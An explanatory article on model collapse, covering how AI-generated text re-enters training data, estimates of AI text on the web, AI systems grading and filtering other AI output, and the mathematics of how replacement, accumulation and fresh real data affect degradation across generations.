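# Model Collapse and the Use of AI to Correct AI

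## How AI output re-enters training and why AI is used to correct AI

Model collapse is the degradation of generative AI models over successive rounds of training on data that earlier models produced. It is a statistical effect that researchers can measure in the trained model. It is part of a wider change in how people build AI, in which developers use models to write training material, grade other models' answers, and find and fix faults that AI has caused. One worry about this reliance is lock-in, a state of values, institutions or power that lasts a very long time because those who would change it cannot. Lock-in is a condition of societies, and it could in principle occur even if the models had not degraded.

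### Generative models and how they train

A generative model is a probability distribution that a computer has learned from examples and can draw new examples from. A language model's distribution covers text. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and given the tokens so far it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole passage:

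p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

To produce text, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. The output is called synthetic data, while real data comes from people or the physical world. A sample always contains less information than the distribution it came from. If a phrase has one chance in 10,000 of appearing in a draw, a batch of 1,000 draws will lack it about nine times in ten, and a model trained only on that batch would then have no evidence that the phrase exists. Rare cases like this make up the tail of the distribution.

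Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of text. Most of that text comes from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses "post-training" for everything afterwards. This includes fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers receive numerical rewards and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities towards answers that score well.

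A rule or a test can supply the reward for a sum or a piece of code. No such check exists for a letter of condolence, so developers train a reward model. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes this as a model of human preferences that acts as the reward function. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns a score r from many such choices, fitted so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is close to 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The reward model then grades the answers of the model being trained, so reinforcement learning can proceed without a live human labeller, as *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) points out.

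### The training loop

In a training loop, a model's output becomes training data for later models. Each round of training a model and sampling from it is called a generation. The loop can form without anyone intending it or knowing about it. For example, someone publishes a page that a chatbot wrote. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives a large part of the public web roughly once a month, copies the page, and a developer builds a pretraining corpus from the archive.

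Developers also train models on AI output deliberately. The usual motive, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that training consumes trillions of words and people have written a limited number. In the textbook's recipe, a generator expands a small seed set into raw synthetic data, which is then filtered and scored. A popular variant has a model rephrase existing web text to improve its presentation while keeping the information. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) mentions two trillion tokens of rephrased text in one dataset, Nemotron-CC. The quantities have grown since. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over eight trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity family of models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. The largest Trinity model was trained on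 17 trillion tokens.

Grades produced by a model also shape what a later model learns, even when none of the grader's text enters the training data. In the baseline set-up of *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria and returns yes or no for each criterion. A program combines these verdicts using the criteria's weights, and the total becomes the reward for the model in training.

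### How much of the web AI has written

How much the accidental route matters depends on how far AI text has spread. In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, the latest from July 2026. They scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) with Open Pangram, a freely available detector, and counted the pages that scored 0.2 or above. In the July snapshot, 10% of pages did. But many pages in the sample predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and are unlikely to contain AI text. Among pages with a publication date after the release, the share was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center cautions that they are not a random subset of the web.

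*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, scored 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots. It estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. For English pages alone, the estimate was 32.8%, more than three times Pew's. The overall share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year over the previous two years.

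Part of the difference lies in how the two groups treated detector error. Pew reports the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues tried to work back from flags to actual AI text. Suppose a detector catches a fraction s of AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction f of human ones. A true share p then produces a flagged share q = s·p + f·(1 − p), which gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

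They estimated the false-alarm rate f mainly from 30 snapshots taken before 2022, in which nearly every flag had to be a false alarm. They estimated s from collections of texts of known origin. Their full model combines two detectors and lets the false-alarm rate vary with the language, length and type of page.

The formula also allows a rough check on Pew's number. Open Pangram flagged around 1% of pages in Pew's snapshots from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues found that it caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text. With those values, the formula adjusts Pew's 10% to roughly 13%, still far below 33%. For missed pages alone to explain the gap, the detector would have to miss about seven in ten AI pages at Pew's cut-off. That is possible, because Pew's cut-off seems to have been stricter. At the setting Visokay and colleagues chose, the same detector wrongly flagged 4.5%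 of English-only pages from before 2022. But the samples also differ. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and they found AI text about twice as often on long pages as on short ones. The estimate probably can't be narrowed beyond a tenth to a third of English-language pages, but both methods show a steep rise.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by a marketing firm, looked only at English-language articles and dated each by its publication. It found that about half of new articles have been mainly AI-written since early 2025, with little change. Even if that share holds steady, the AI share of all online text will keep rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones. All of these figures are well below the 90% of online content that a 2022 Europol report, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed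 the web yet* (2025), estimated AI would generate by 2026.

Detectors are much more accurate on clean test sets than on the web. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. On web pages from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. Its false alarms clustered by site, which suggests that page templates trigger them. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, so much of the problem comes from Open Pangram, the free detector that both large surveys mainly used.

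Partly AI-written text is harder for all of these detectors to classify. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI and half as human, and the two detectors disagreed on 118. It counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI, which makes false alarms more likely. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false-alarm rate rises about tenfold when "mixed" counts as AI and low-confidence verdicts are included.

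These web shares do not translate directly into shares of training data, because developers filter what they collect. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its model of the same name, describes removing "batched auto-generated and templated content" from web data to lower the risk of model collapse.

### The correction loop

Filtering of this kind is part of what can be called the correction loop, in which AI systems find, filter, grade or fix the faults of AI systems. *No Model Required* (2026) describes "surplexity" filtering, which uses a model to score each document by how unpredictable its words are to that model. It keeps the surprising documents, on the theory that a model's own output tends to look predictable to it. In *DeepSeek-V4*, on tasks with no easy test, the model under training also grades answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning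 improves both its grading and its answering.

Repair changes the faulty output or the model that produced it. A commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an online essay, outlines how software could split each chatbot answer into factual claims, AI agents could look up every claim in trusted sources, and training could then push the model towards the corrected answer. Monitoring takes place while a system is running. A second model might read a coding agent's commands as they appear and hold for human review any command that would delete a customer database.

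The most obvious reason to use machines for such work is volume. Eight trillion tokens is roughly six trillion words, which would take about 200,000 people a full working year to read once at 250 words a minute. Machines are also much faster. Visokay and colleagues measured Open Pangram at 30 texts a second, fast enough to process their 5.1 million pages in about two days. Cost matters most in grading, because conventional reward models need many human comparisons, while DeepSeek reports better performance with only a "minimal set" of human annotations.

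Another reason to use AI reviewers is that human review is of limited use for some tasks, whatever the budget. Most reviewers may be unable to judge a long proof or a change that runs through a million lines of code, and another model may be the only thing available that can read all of it. But this reason is weakened by the fact that the harder the work is for people to judge, the harder it is for them to tell whether the AI reviewer judged it well.

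### Feedback that reduces an error and feedback that amplifies it

Training AI on AI output and using AI to correct AI are both feedback systems. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* borrows the term "closed-loop" from control theory, where it describes a system whose outputs return to it as inputs. Whether this feedback helps depends on what the system compares its output with.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 measures a gap of three degrees and runs the heater, which shrinks the gap. If its sensor is mistakenly connected to the thermostat's own setting, the feedback loop no longer includes the room. The thermostat compares 20 with 20 at any room temperature, so the heater stays off and the display shows 20 while the room cools.

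A line of algebra covers the cases. Let e_n be the error after n rounds, and suppose that

e_{n+1} = a · e_n + u_n

where u_n is whatever fresh error the new round brings. A thermostat that reads the room and removes half the gap each time has a = 0.5, and three degrees become 1.5, then 0.75. With a = 1 nothing removes old errors, and new ones pile up on top of them; the thermostat that reads its own setting is in this position. With a above 1 each round enlarges the error it inherited. At a = 1.2, three degrees become more than 18 in ten rounds.

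When models train on unchecked model output, nothing compares that output with the outside world. Each generation treats the previous generation's sample as the truth, including its mistakes and gaps. A correction loop can do worse if its checker is wrong, because it then amplifies errors instead of correcting them. The commenter who sketched the fact-checking chatbot recognized this problem. If the research step picks up a false fact, the system will then discard or downweight training text that contradicts it, so the next model never sees the evidence that would correct the error.

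The essay's author would restrict AI systems that improve themselves or train other AIs without a person in the loop. Another commenter objected that factories have run neural networks in closed loops since the mid-1990s, with hard limits on how far and how fast the system may adjust. The objection seems partly right, but a factory controller has sensors on the process it controls.

An independent check on AI training uses a standard that does not change with the model, and it does not share the model's errors. Running code against tests often comes close. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-V3.2 produced worked examples of computer tasks to train another model. Where tests existed, the researchers tried keeping only the examples that passed. The judge in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement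 Learning* meets only the first condition. It stays fixed while the other model learns, so its standard cannot drift, but any blind spots it has affect the reward directly. In DeepSeek-V4, the grader and the model being graded are the same network, so they change together. On tasks without a test, the small set of human annotations has to serve as the independent check.

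## Model collapse: what is lost when models train on model output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process across generations of models, in which each model's output pollutes the next model's training set and later models misrepresent the real distribution. Much later work starts from this definition, although researchers still dispute what should count as model collapse. In early collapse, a model starts to lose information about the tails of the distribution, which is easy to miss because rare cases contribute little to an average score. In late collapse, the model converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance.

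They attribute the process to errors that compound from one generation to the next. The main error comes from training on finite samples, because any sample can leave something out. Another comes from models that are too limited to represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate humps puts a lot of probability in the gap between them, however much data there is. The training procedure also adds errors, for example through a bias in the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. These errors would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

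### How a rare event disappears

To isolate the effect of finite samples, assume that each model copies the frequencies in its training data exactly. Assume also that each generation trains only on the newest synthetic data, which is the arrangement known as replacement. An event with probability q is missing from a single draw with probability 1 − q, and from all of M independent draws with probability

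(1 − q)^M

An event with a 1% probability has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of never appearing in 100 draws. If it doesn't appear, the next model assigns it a probability of zero, so it never returns. If it does appear, it might appear once or three times, and its new share becomes the starting point for the next draw. After ten generations, the event is gone in about 84% of runs. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift, in which a rare gene variant can vanish from a small population by chance alone.

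Sampling is unbiased, so the event's expected share stays at q in every generation. But the process stops only when all M samples are identical, and by then the event's share is either 0 or 1. For the expected share to remain q, the event must take over in a fraction q of runs and vanish in the rest. An event that starts at 1% therefore vanishes in 99% of runs, and even one that starts at 60% vanishes in 40% of them.

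Shumailov and colleagues give 1 − q as the probability of "sampling no data at some generation". This is correct if the phrase means eventually losing the event, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives the same value for eventual loss. But a reader could easily take it to mean the chance of missing the event in a single round, which is 37% in the example above, not 99%.

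*Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) changes a different expression in the paper and leaves the 1 − q passage as it was. The paper divides the training data into a share α from the new model, a share β from the previous generation's data and a share γ from the original distribution. The first version set α and γ to zero for the mathematical examples, which would have left out the new model's output. The correction sets β and γ to zero instead.

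How fast a model loses an event depends on how often the event occurred in the original data. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations a word survives grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original corpus. By their formula, a word that occurs once has about a 2% chance of surviving 100 generations, while a word that occurs 100 times has about an 86% chance. They also ran chains of simple models that predict each word from the few before it, with a million tokens per generation. The fraction of the vocabulary that survived stayed close to their theoretical bounds.

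### Why the average run misleads

With continuous data there is a similar gap between the average over many runs and what happens in a typical one. Take a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Draw n samples, compute their mean and variance, use these as the parameters of a new normal distribution, and repeat. One generation of this process is

μ_{t+1} = μ_t + (σ_t / √n) · Z

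σ²_{t+1} = σ²_t · C / (n − 1)

Here Z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and C is distributed like the sum of the squares of n − 1 independent draws from the same distribution. C averages n − 1, so the factor that multiplies the variance averages 1, and the expected variance stays at σ₀² in every generation.

Individual runs behave differently from the average because the factors multiply. Suppose for simplicity that each generation multiplied the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. After two generations the variance would be 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 or 0.25 times the original. These four equally likely values average 1, but three of them are below 1.

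For the actual factor, the average logarithm is close to −1/(n − 1), so the typical variance after t generations is about

σ₀² · exp(−t / (n − 1))

With n = 100, the typical variance halves about every 69 generations and is about 0.6% of the original after 500. The expected variance still equals the original because a very small number of runs have very large variances.

The mean shows the same split. Each step has an expected squared size of σ₀²/n, so the expected squared drift after t generations is t · σ₀²/n, which grows without limit. In a typical run, however, the steps shrink along with σ_t. Adding up their typical squared sizes gives

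(σ₀² / n) · (1 + e^{−1/(n−1)} + e^{−2/(n−1)} + …) ≈ σ₀²

so the mean usually comes to rest within one or two original standard deviations of where it started. A larger n delays this without much changing how far the mean ends up from the truth.

Shumailov and colleagues state a more general theorem, for data in any number of dimensions. The original data can have any distribution D₀, provided that the first sample has some variance. If each generation fits a Gaussian using unbiased estimates from a fixed number of samples, then as t grows

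E[W₂²(N(μ_t, Σ_t), D₀)] → ∞, and Σ_t → 0 almost surely

Σ_t is the covariance matrix, the many-dimensional counterpart of the variance, and "almost surely" means with probability 1. W₂ is the Wasserstein-2 distance, a measure of how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Between two one-dimensional Gaussians, its square is (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)². The divergence is an average over runs, whereas the loss of variance happens in each run. The paper's summary, that the approximation diverges "arbitrarily far" from the original, is therefore easy to misread as a claim about each run. Suresh and colleagues show that in the one-dimensional case the mean of every run settles at a finite value.

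Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, make the contrast sharper by holding the mean fixed and estimating only the variance. The expected squared error of the variance after T generations is then

[(1 + 2/n)^T − 1] · σ⁴

For n = 100 and T = 500, the average squared error is about 20,000σ⁴. In a typical run, however, the variance almost vanishes, so the squared error is about σ⁴. They argue that an average over infinitely many runs can be a poor guide for language models because developers carry out only a few runs.

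These results assume that each generation's data replaces the last and that the sample size stays fixed. Xu and colleagues show that if only the mean is unknown, doubling the sample each generation keeps the expected squared error of the estimated mean below 2/n times the variance. Keeping old data also changes the outcome. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that Gaussian estimates from accumulated data converge on the truth if any fixed share of each new batch is real.

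Finite sampling shrinks the overall variance of a large dataset very slowly. With a million samples per generation, the typical variance takes about 690,000 generations to halve. An obscure fact can still disappear almost at once, because the dataset may contain only two or three examples of it. But when a neural network degrades broadly within five or ten generations, finite sampling is probably not the only cause.

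### Errors that larger samples do not remove

The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) includes a case in which detail is lost even with unlimited samples, because the estimation method penalizes complicated distributions. Many methods do this to avoid fitting noise. Each generation applies the penalty again to an estimate that earlier generations have already simplified. If one round kept 90% of some fine detail, ten rounds would keep about 35%.

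In the supplement, the researchers also fitted a Gaussian mixture, a model that adds several bell curves together, to two clusters of points and drew a thousand samples each generation. By generation 50 the fitted shape was very different from the original, and by generation 2,000 it had almost no variance. For a single Gaussian with the same sample size, the formula above would leave about 95% of the variance at generation 50. The two models aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that fitting errors contributed to the change. In another run, a small image model trained on handwritten digits produced blends of all the digits after 20 generations.

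Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide a newer example. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) separates four sources of error in these models and shows that truncation, the error from cutting the denoising process short, is enough to cause progressive drift from the real data. Its training loop includes some fresh real data in every generation.

### The language-model experiment

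The best-known experiment in the Nature paper used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. They then fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which made up a dataset the same size as the original. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

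They measured the result by perplexity on real test text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When no original data was kept for later training, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28, an increase in test loss of ln(28/20), or about 0.34 per token. The paper also gives a mean perplexity of 34 for the model fine-tuned on real data, which is hard to reconcile with a starting point of 20, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. Before any fine-tuning the model scored 115, so the later generations still retained much of what the first one had learned.

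When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation, performance fell only slightly. But they also trained those models for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the original data. Even the condition without original data still relied on it for prompts to generate the synthetic text.

The researchers generated the text with five-way beam search, which tracks the five most probable partial continuations and returns a highly probable one. This favors common text even if the model has learned the distribution perfectly, so some of the narrowing probably came from beam search rather than from training. To test whether repeated phrases explained the collapse, the researchers penalized repetition during generation. The penalty led the models to produce less suitable continuations, and perplexity doubled compared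 with the original experiment.

The researchers also used the first model to score text from later generations. More and more of that text was highly predictable to the first model, as the theory of disappearing tails would suggest. But later generations also produced a growing number of sequences that the first model would almost never have written, so the models were adding false rare cases while losing real ones. In one published example, which starts from a prompt about medieval church towers, generation 1 continues with a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, generation 5 with a long list of languages, and generation 9 with jackrabbits whose tails are black, white, blue, red and yellow.

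### Image quality and diversity can move in opposite directions

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained each generation of image models from scratch. "MAD" stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. Their first model, a StyleGAN2 image generator, was trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, and each later model was trained on 70,000 images generated by its predecessor. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the images became more visible with each generation. The researchers suspect that the network's architecture causes the pattern, in which case training on generated images amplified a systematic error.

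They scored the images for quality, using precision, and for diversity, using recall. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of what the model generates. For faces, both scores declined within five generations. A diffusion model trained on 60,000 handwritten digits also declined, and by generation 10 its digits were illegible.

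However, people usually select which of a model's outputs to use. They keep the pictures they like, and many generators have a setting that favors typical, good-looking results over unusual ones. Alemohammad and colleagues represent this bias by a number λ, where 1 means no bias and lower values mean stronger bias. In their Gaussian model, the samples have λ times the fitted variance, so the expected variance after t generations is λ^t times the original. At λ = 0.7, only 17% of the variance remains after five generations. Finite sampling alone, with 70,000 samples, would typically remove less than 0.01% over the same period.

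The image models followed this pattern. With biased sampling, precision rose while recall fell faster than it did without the bias. The digits stayed legible, but the model eventually kept producing nearly the same ten. Anyone judging the images one at a time would have thought the model was improving. In the experiments, training on a fixed set of real images alongside the generated ones slowed the decline, and adding enough fresh real images in each generation prevented it.

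Coarse measures of diversity can also miss losses. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image models on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing and accessories, and added random perturbations to some synthetic examples before each retraining. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their share in the reference data. The perturbations had pushed other items across the classifier's boundary into the "bag" category while scattering the typical bags, so a count of bags would have missed the loss.

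### Fluent text with fewer correct facts

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, looked for a comparable gap in language models between how well a model writes and how much it gets right. (They use "knowledge collapse" for an effect in a model, but the term can also mean a narrowing of what a society knows.) They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on versions of WikiText-2 that were 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. Each generation received only half a pass through the data. They tested the model on 100 questions from each of five subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

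At 25% and 50% synthetic data, accuracy fell while the answers kept their proper form and the model remained confident. On a question about Spanish motives in the Americas, the original model in the 25% run gave the right answer with probability 0.999, but by generation 6 the model gave a wrong answer with probability 0.936. The 50% run had switched to the same wrong answer by generation 4. With entirely synthetic data, a sample passage had become a loop of "the neighboring kingdoms of the neighboring kingdoms" by generation 8, and later text was gibberish.

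Some automatic measures did not reflect the damage. In the fully synthetic run, the model's perplexity on real text rose sharply between generations 5 and 10, but its perplexity on its own text stayed fairly stable because it was becoming good at predicting its own mistakes. A score meant to measure how well answers matched the correct ones even rose late in that run, apparently because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

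The evidence for a separate loss of facts is suggestive but weak. With 100 questions in a subject, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its main text uses α for the synthetic share, but one passage in the appendix uses it for the real share. In the example about Spanish motives, the unmodified starting model answers correctly in two runs and wrongly in the third, although it should be the same model in all three.

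A more basic problem is that the paper lists no run with entirely real data. Repeated fine-tuning on Wikipedia text could make a small model worse at exam questions even if people had written all of it. Accuracy declined earlier when the synthetic share was higher, which points to the synthetic data as a cause. But when Keisha and colleagues used synthetic text about world religions, accuracy on questions about that subject fell about 15 times more slowly, so the topic of the training text mattered too.

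## Replacement, accumulation and mixing: when collapse happens

Most of the experiments in the previous section discarded each generation's data before training the next model. Developers usually keep old web crawls and add to them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) notes that the training data for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion over three versions. Under accumulation, each model trains on the original real data plus everything earlier models have generated. Developers can also mix fresh real data into every round, whether or not they keep the old data. These choices largely determine whether errors grow without limit, level off or shrink.

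### What keeping the old data does

Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the difference for linear regression, which predicts a number y from d input numbers x by giving each input a weight. Real examples follow

y = x · w* + noise

where w* holds the true weights and the noise has variance σ². Generation 1 estimates the weights from T real examples. It then produces a new label for each of the same T inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and generation 2 learns from those labels. The test error is the average squared gap between a model's prediction and the true value of x · w* on new inputs.

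Generation 1 has a test error of c = σ²d / (T − d − 1). Under replacement, each generation inherits its predecessor's error and adds an independent error of the same size, so the test error after n generations is c · n.

Under accumulation, generation n fits n batches at once, and its weights are the average of the weights that each batch would give alone. The first n − 1 batches average to the previous model's weights, ŵ_{n−1}. The newest batch gives ŵ_{n−1} + ε_n, where ε_n is the error from its noise. Together they give

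ŵ_n = [(n − 1) · ŵ_{n−1} + ŵ_{n−1} + ε_n] / n = ŵ_{n−1} + ε_n / n

The new error enters at 1/n of its full size, so it adds only c/n² to the squared error:

E_n = c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < c · π²/6 ≈ 1.645c

The table gives test errors as multiples of c. It includes an intermediate case, where developers discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic set each time, and a benchmark where every batch has real labels.

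| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Replacement with growing synthetic sets | 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Accumulation | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Real labels in every batch | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In the intermediate case, generation 10 has as many examples as it would under accumulation, but the error still grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of n. So accumulation works partly because it keeps the original data, since more data alone would not be enough. Although accumulation bounds the error, after ten generations the error is still 55% higher than after the first, and about 15 times what ten batches of real labels would have given.

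Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained small language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. They started from TinyStories, which contains 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size, and the next model trained either on that dataset alone (replacement) or on all the datasets so far (accumulation). Replacement raised the test loss at every model size, while under accumulation it stayed level or fell. The loss rose faster under replacement when sampling favored likely words more strongly. Models in a control run with growing synthetic datasets also got worse, but more slowly, as the regression result would suggest.

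However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. The stories are also written at a kindergarten reading level and probably have a much thinner tail than human text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that keeping the first dataset preserves a model's fit to that dataset, but much weaker evidence that it preserves obscure facts or unusual styles.

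Their other experiments had more varied results. For a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, test loss stayed roughly constant over eight generations of accumulation. Under replacement, nearly all the damage came in the first synthetic generation. For variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, trained on faces, the error rose even under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. The paper also mentions an earlier experiment, with a different architecture and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation, but it doesn't explain why the results differed.

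Accumulation also takes more compute with each generation, because generation n trains on n times as much data as the first. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested a version that needs less compute, in which the pool of data grows but each generation trains on a subset of fixed size. They tried it on Gaussian estimation, on kernel density estimation (which builds a distribution by placing a small bump on every data point) and on fine-tuned language models. Test loss worsened gradually, whereas full accumulation kept it stable and replacement led to collapse.

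Rare data is especially likely to be lost when the training budget is fixed. Suppose ten equal batches have accumulated and only the first is real. A random subset the size of one batch has a one-in-ten chance of including any given real document. If only one document records a fact and no model has repeated it, the next model's training data will probably not include that fact.

### How much fresh real data is enough

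New human text keeps arriving, but much of it comes mixed with AI text that developers can't reliably pick out. Turgeman and Tirer modelled this situation for a Gaussian with an unknown mean and covariance. In round t, a share r_t of the new batch is real, and the model trains on the whole accumulated pool without knowing which samples are which. They proved that the estimates converge on the truth if and only if

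Σ r_t · (size of batch t / size of the pool after adding it) = ∞

Each term is the fraction of the pool that is newly arrived real data. With equal batches, a batch's share of the pool falls like 1/t, so the condition becomes Σ r_t / t = ∞. Any constant real share satisfies it. A real share that shrinks towards zero also satisfies it if it shrinks slowly enough. A share of 1/ln t, which drops from about 22% in round 100 to about 11% in round 10,000, shrinks slowly enough, but a share of 1/√t, which drops from 10% to 1% over the same period, shrinks too fast.

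Without new real data, the squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its starting value, much as in the regression model. In both cases, accumulation stops the error from growing without limit, but the model continues to improve only with new real data.

Convergence can be too slow to be of much practical use. If more than half of each batch is real, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool. This is the same rate as for purely real data, though the error is larger throughout. If the real share r is below half, the squared error falls only in proportion to N^(−2r). Halving it takes 32 times as much data when 10% of each batch is real, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 1% is.

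Graphite's count put AI text at about half of new English-language articles, so some parts of the web may already be near the halfway point. The exact threshold may not carry over from Gaussians to language models, but Turgeman and Tirer's calculations suggest why detection becomes more valuable as the AI share rises. In a pool of a million samples built from batches that were 90% to 95% synthetic, the real samples alone would be worth about a thousand times as much as the whole pool.

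They also trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Image quality improved from its starting level whenever the batches contained some real images. But when the synthetic share was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. They suspect the simple model and training method were responsible.

A more dramatic claim reached the general press in June 2026, when Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reported that even tiny amounts of human data may stop AI from degrading itself. A King's College London statement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), put the amount needed as low as one outside data point.

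In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study exponential families, a class of relatively simple statistical models that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as calls per hour. In each round, they discard the old data and retrain the model on M of its own samples and m real ones. With m = 0 and standard fitting, the model ends up producing only a few possible outcomes. Adding one real sample in every round can prevent this, even if M grows without limit.

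Preventing collapse in this sense doesn't make the model accurate. In the Poisson case, the paper's formula implies that the estimated mean has a long-run variance of ϑ₀/(2m), where ϑ₀ is the true mean and m is the number of real observations in each round. The average of k real observations has a variance of ϑ₀/k. So a model that receives one real observation per round is, in the long run, about as accurate as an estimate from two real observations, even if every round also contains a million synthetic ones. If the true mean is 10, the standard deviation of its estimate is about 2.2.

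Jangjoo and colleagues say that the effect of outside data depends on the details of the model, and that large neural networks work in a very different regime from the one they analyzed. According to King's College London, the group found a similar effect in another simple class of models and hopes to test neural networks. The result shows that a little outside data matters far more in a closed loop than in ordinary statistics, but it is not evidence that a chatbot's developer would need only a handful of human documents.

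*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) analyzes a loop in which a fixed share of each round's data is fresh and real. A simple version of the reasoning behind such error bounds uses total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let e_n be this distance between the model and the real data. Mixing in a real share r reduces the inherited error to (1 − r) · e_n. If the next round of training adds at most u, then

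e_{n+1} ≤ (1 − r) · e_n + u

and in the long run the error stays below u/r. With 10% real data, it can settle at up to ten times what one round adds. The bound is therefore only useful if u is small. More data may not make it so, because part of u is the truncation error that *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* isolates.

No one seems to have settled the minimum share of human data for language models. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) point out that an earlier lower bound on the ratio of human to synthetic data can become uninformative for distributions over very many categories, such as words. They derive new guarantees using a distance measure better suited to such distributions.

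### When models train on one another

The web contains the output of many models, so a developer's training data includes text from competitors' systems as well as its own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network. Each point is a model or data source, and an arrow runs from one to another if the second trains on data from the first. A source that never changes counts as stable, whether it is natural data or the output of a frozen model.

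In one example network, a model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does a second model that trains on both the first model and a stable source. The first model's error grows without limit, so even a small fixed share of it eventually outweighs everything else. A third model trains only on another model's output but doesn't collapse, because that other model learns from stable sources. Whether a model collapses depends on whether any of its sources, direct or indirect, has lost all contact with stable data.

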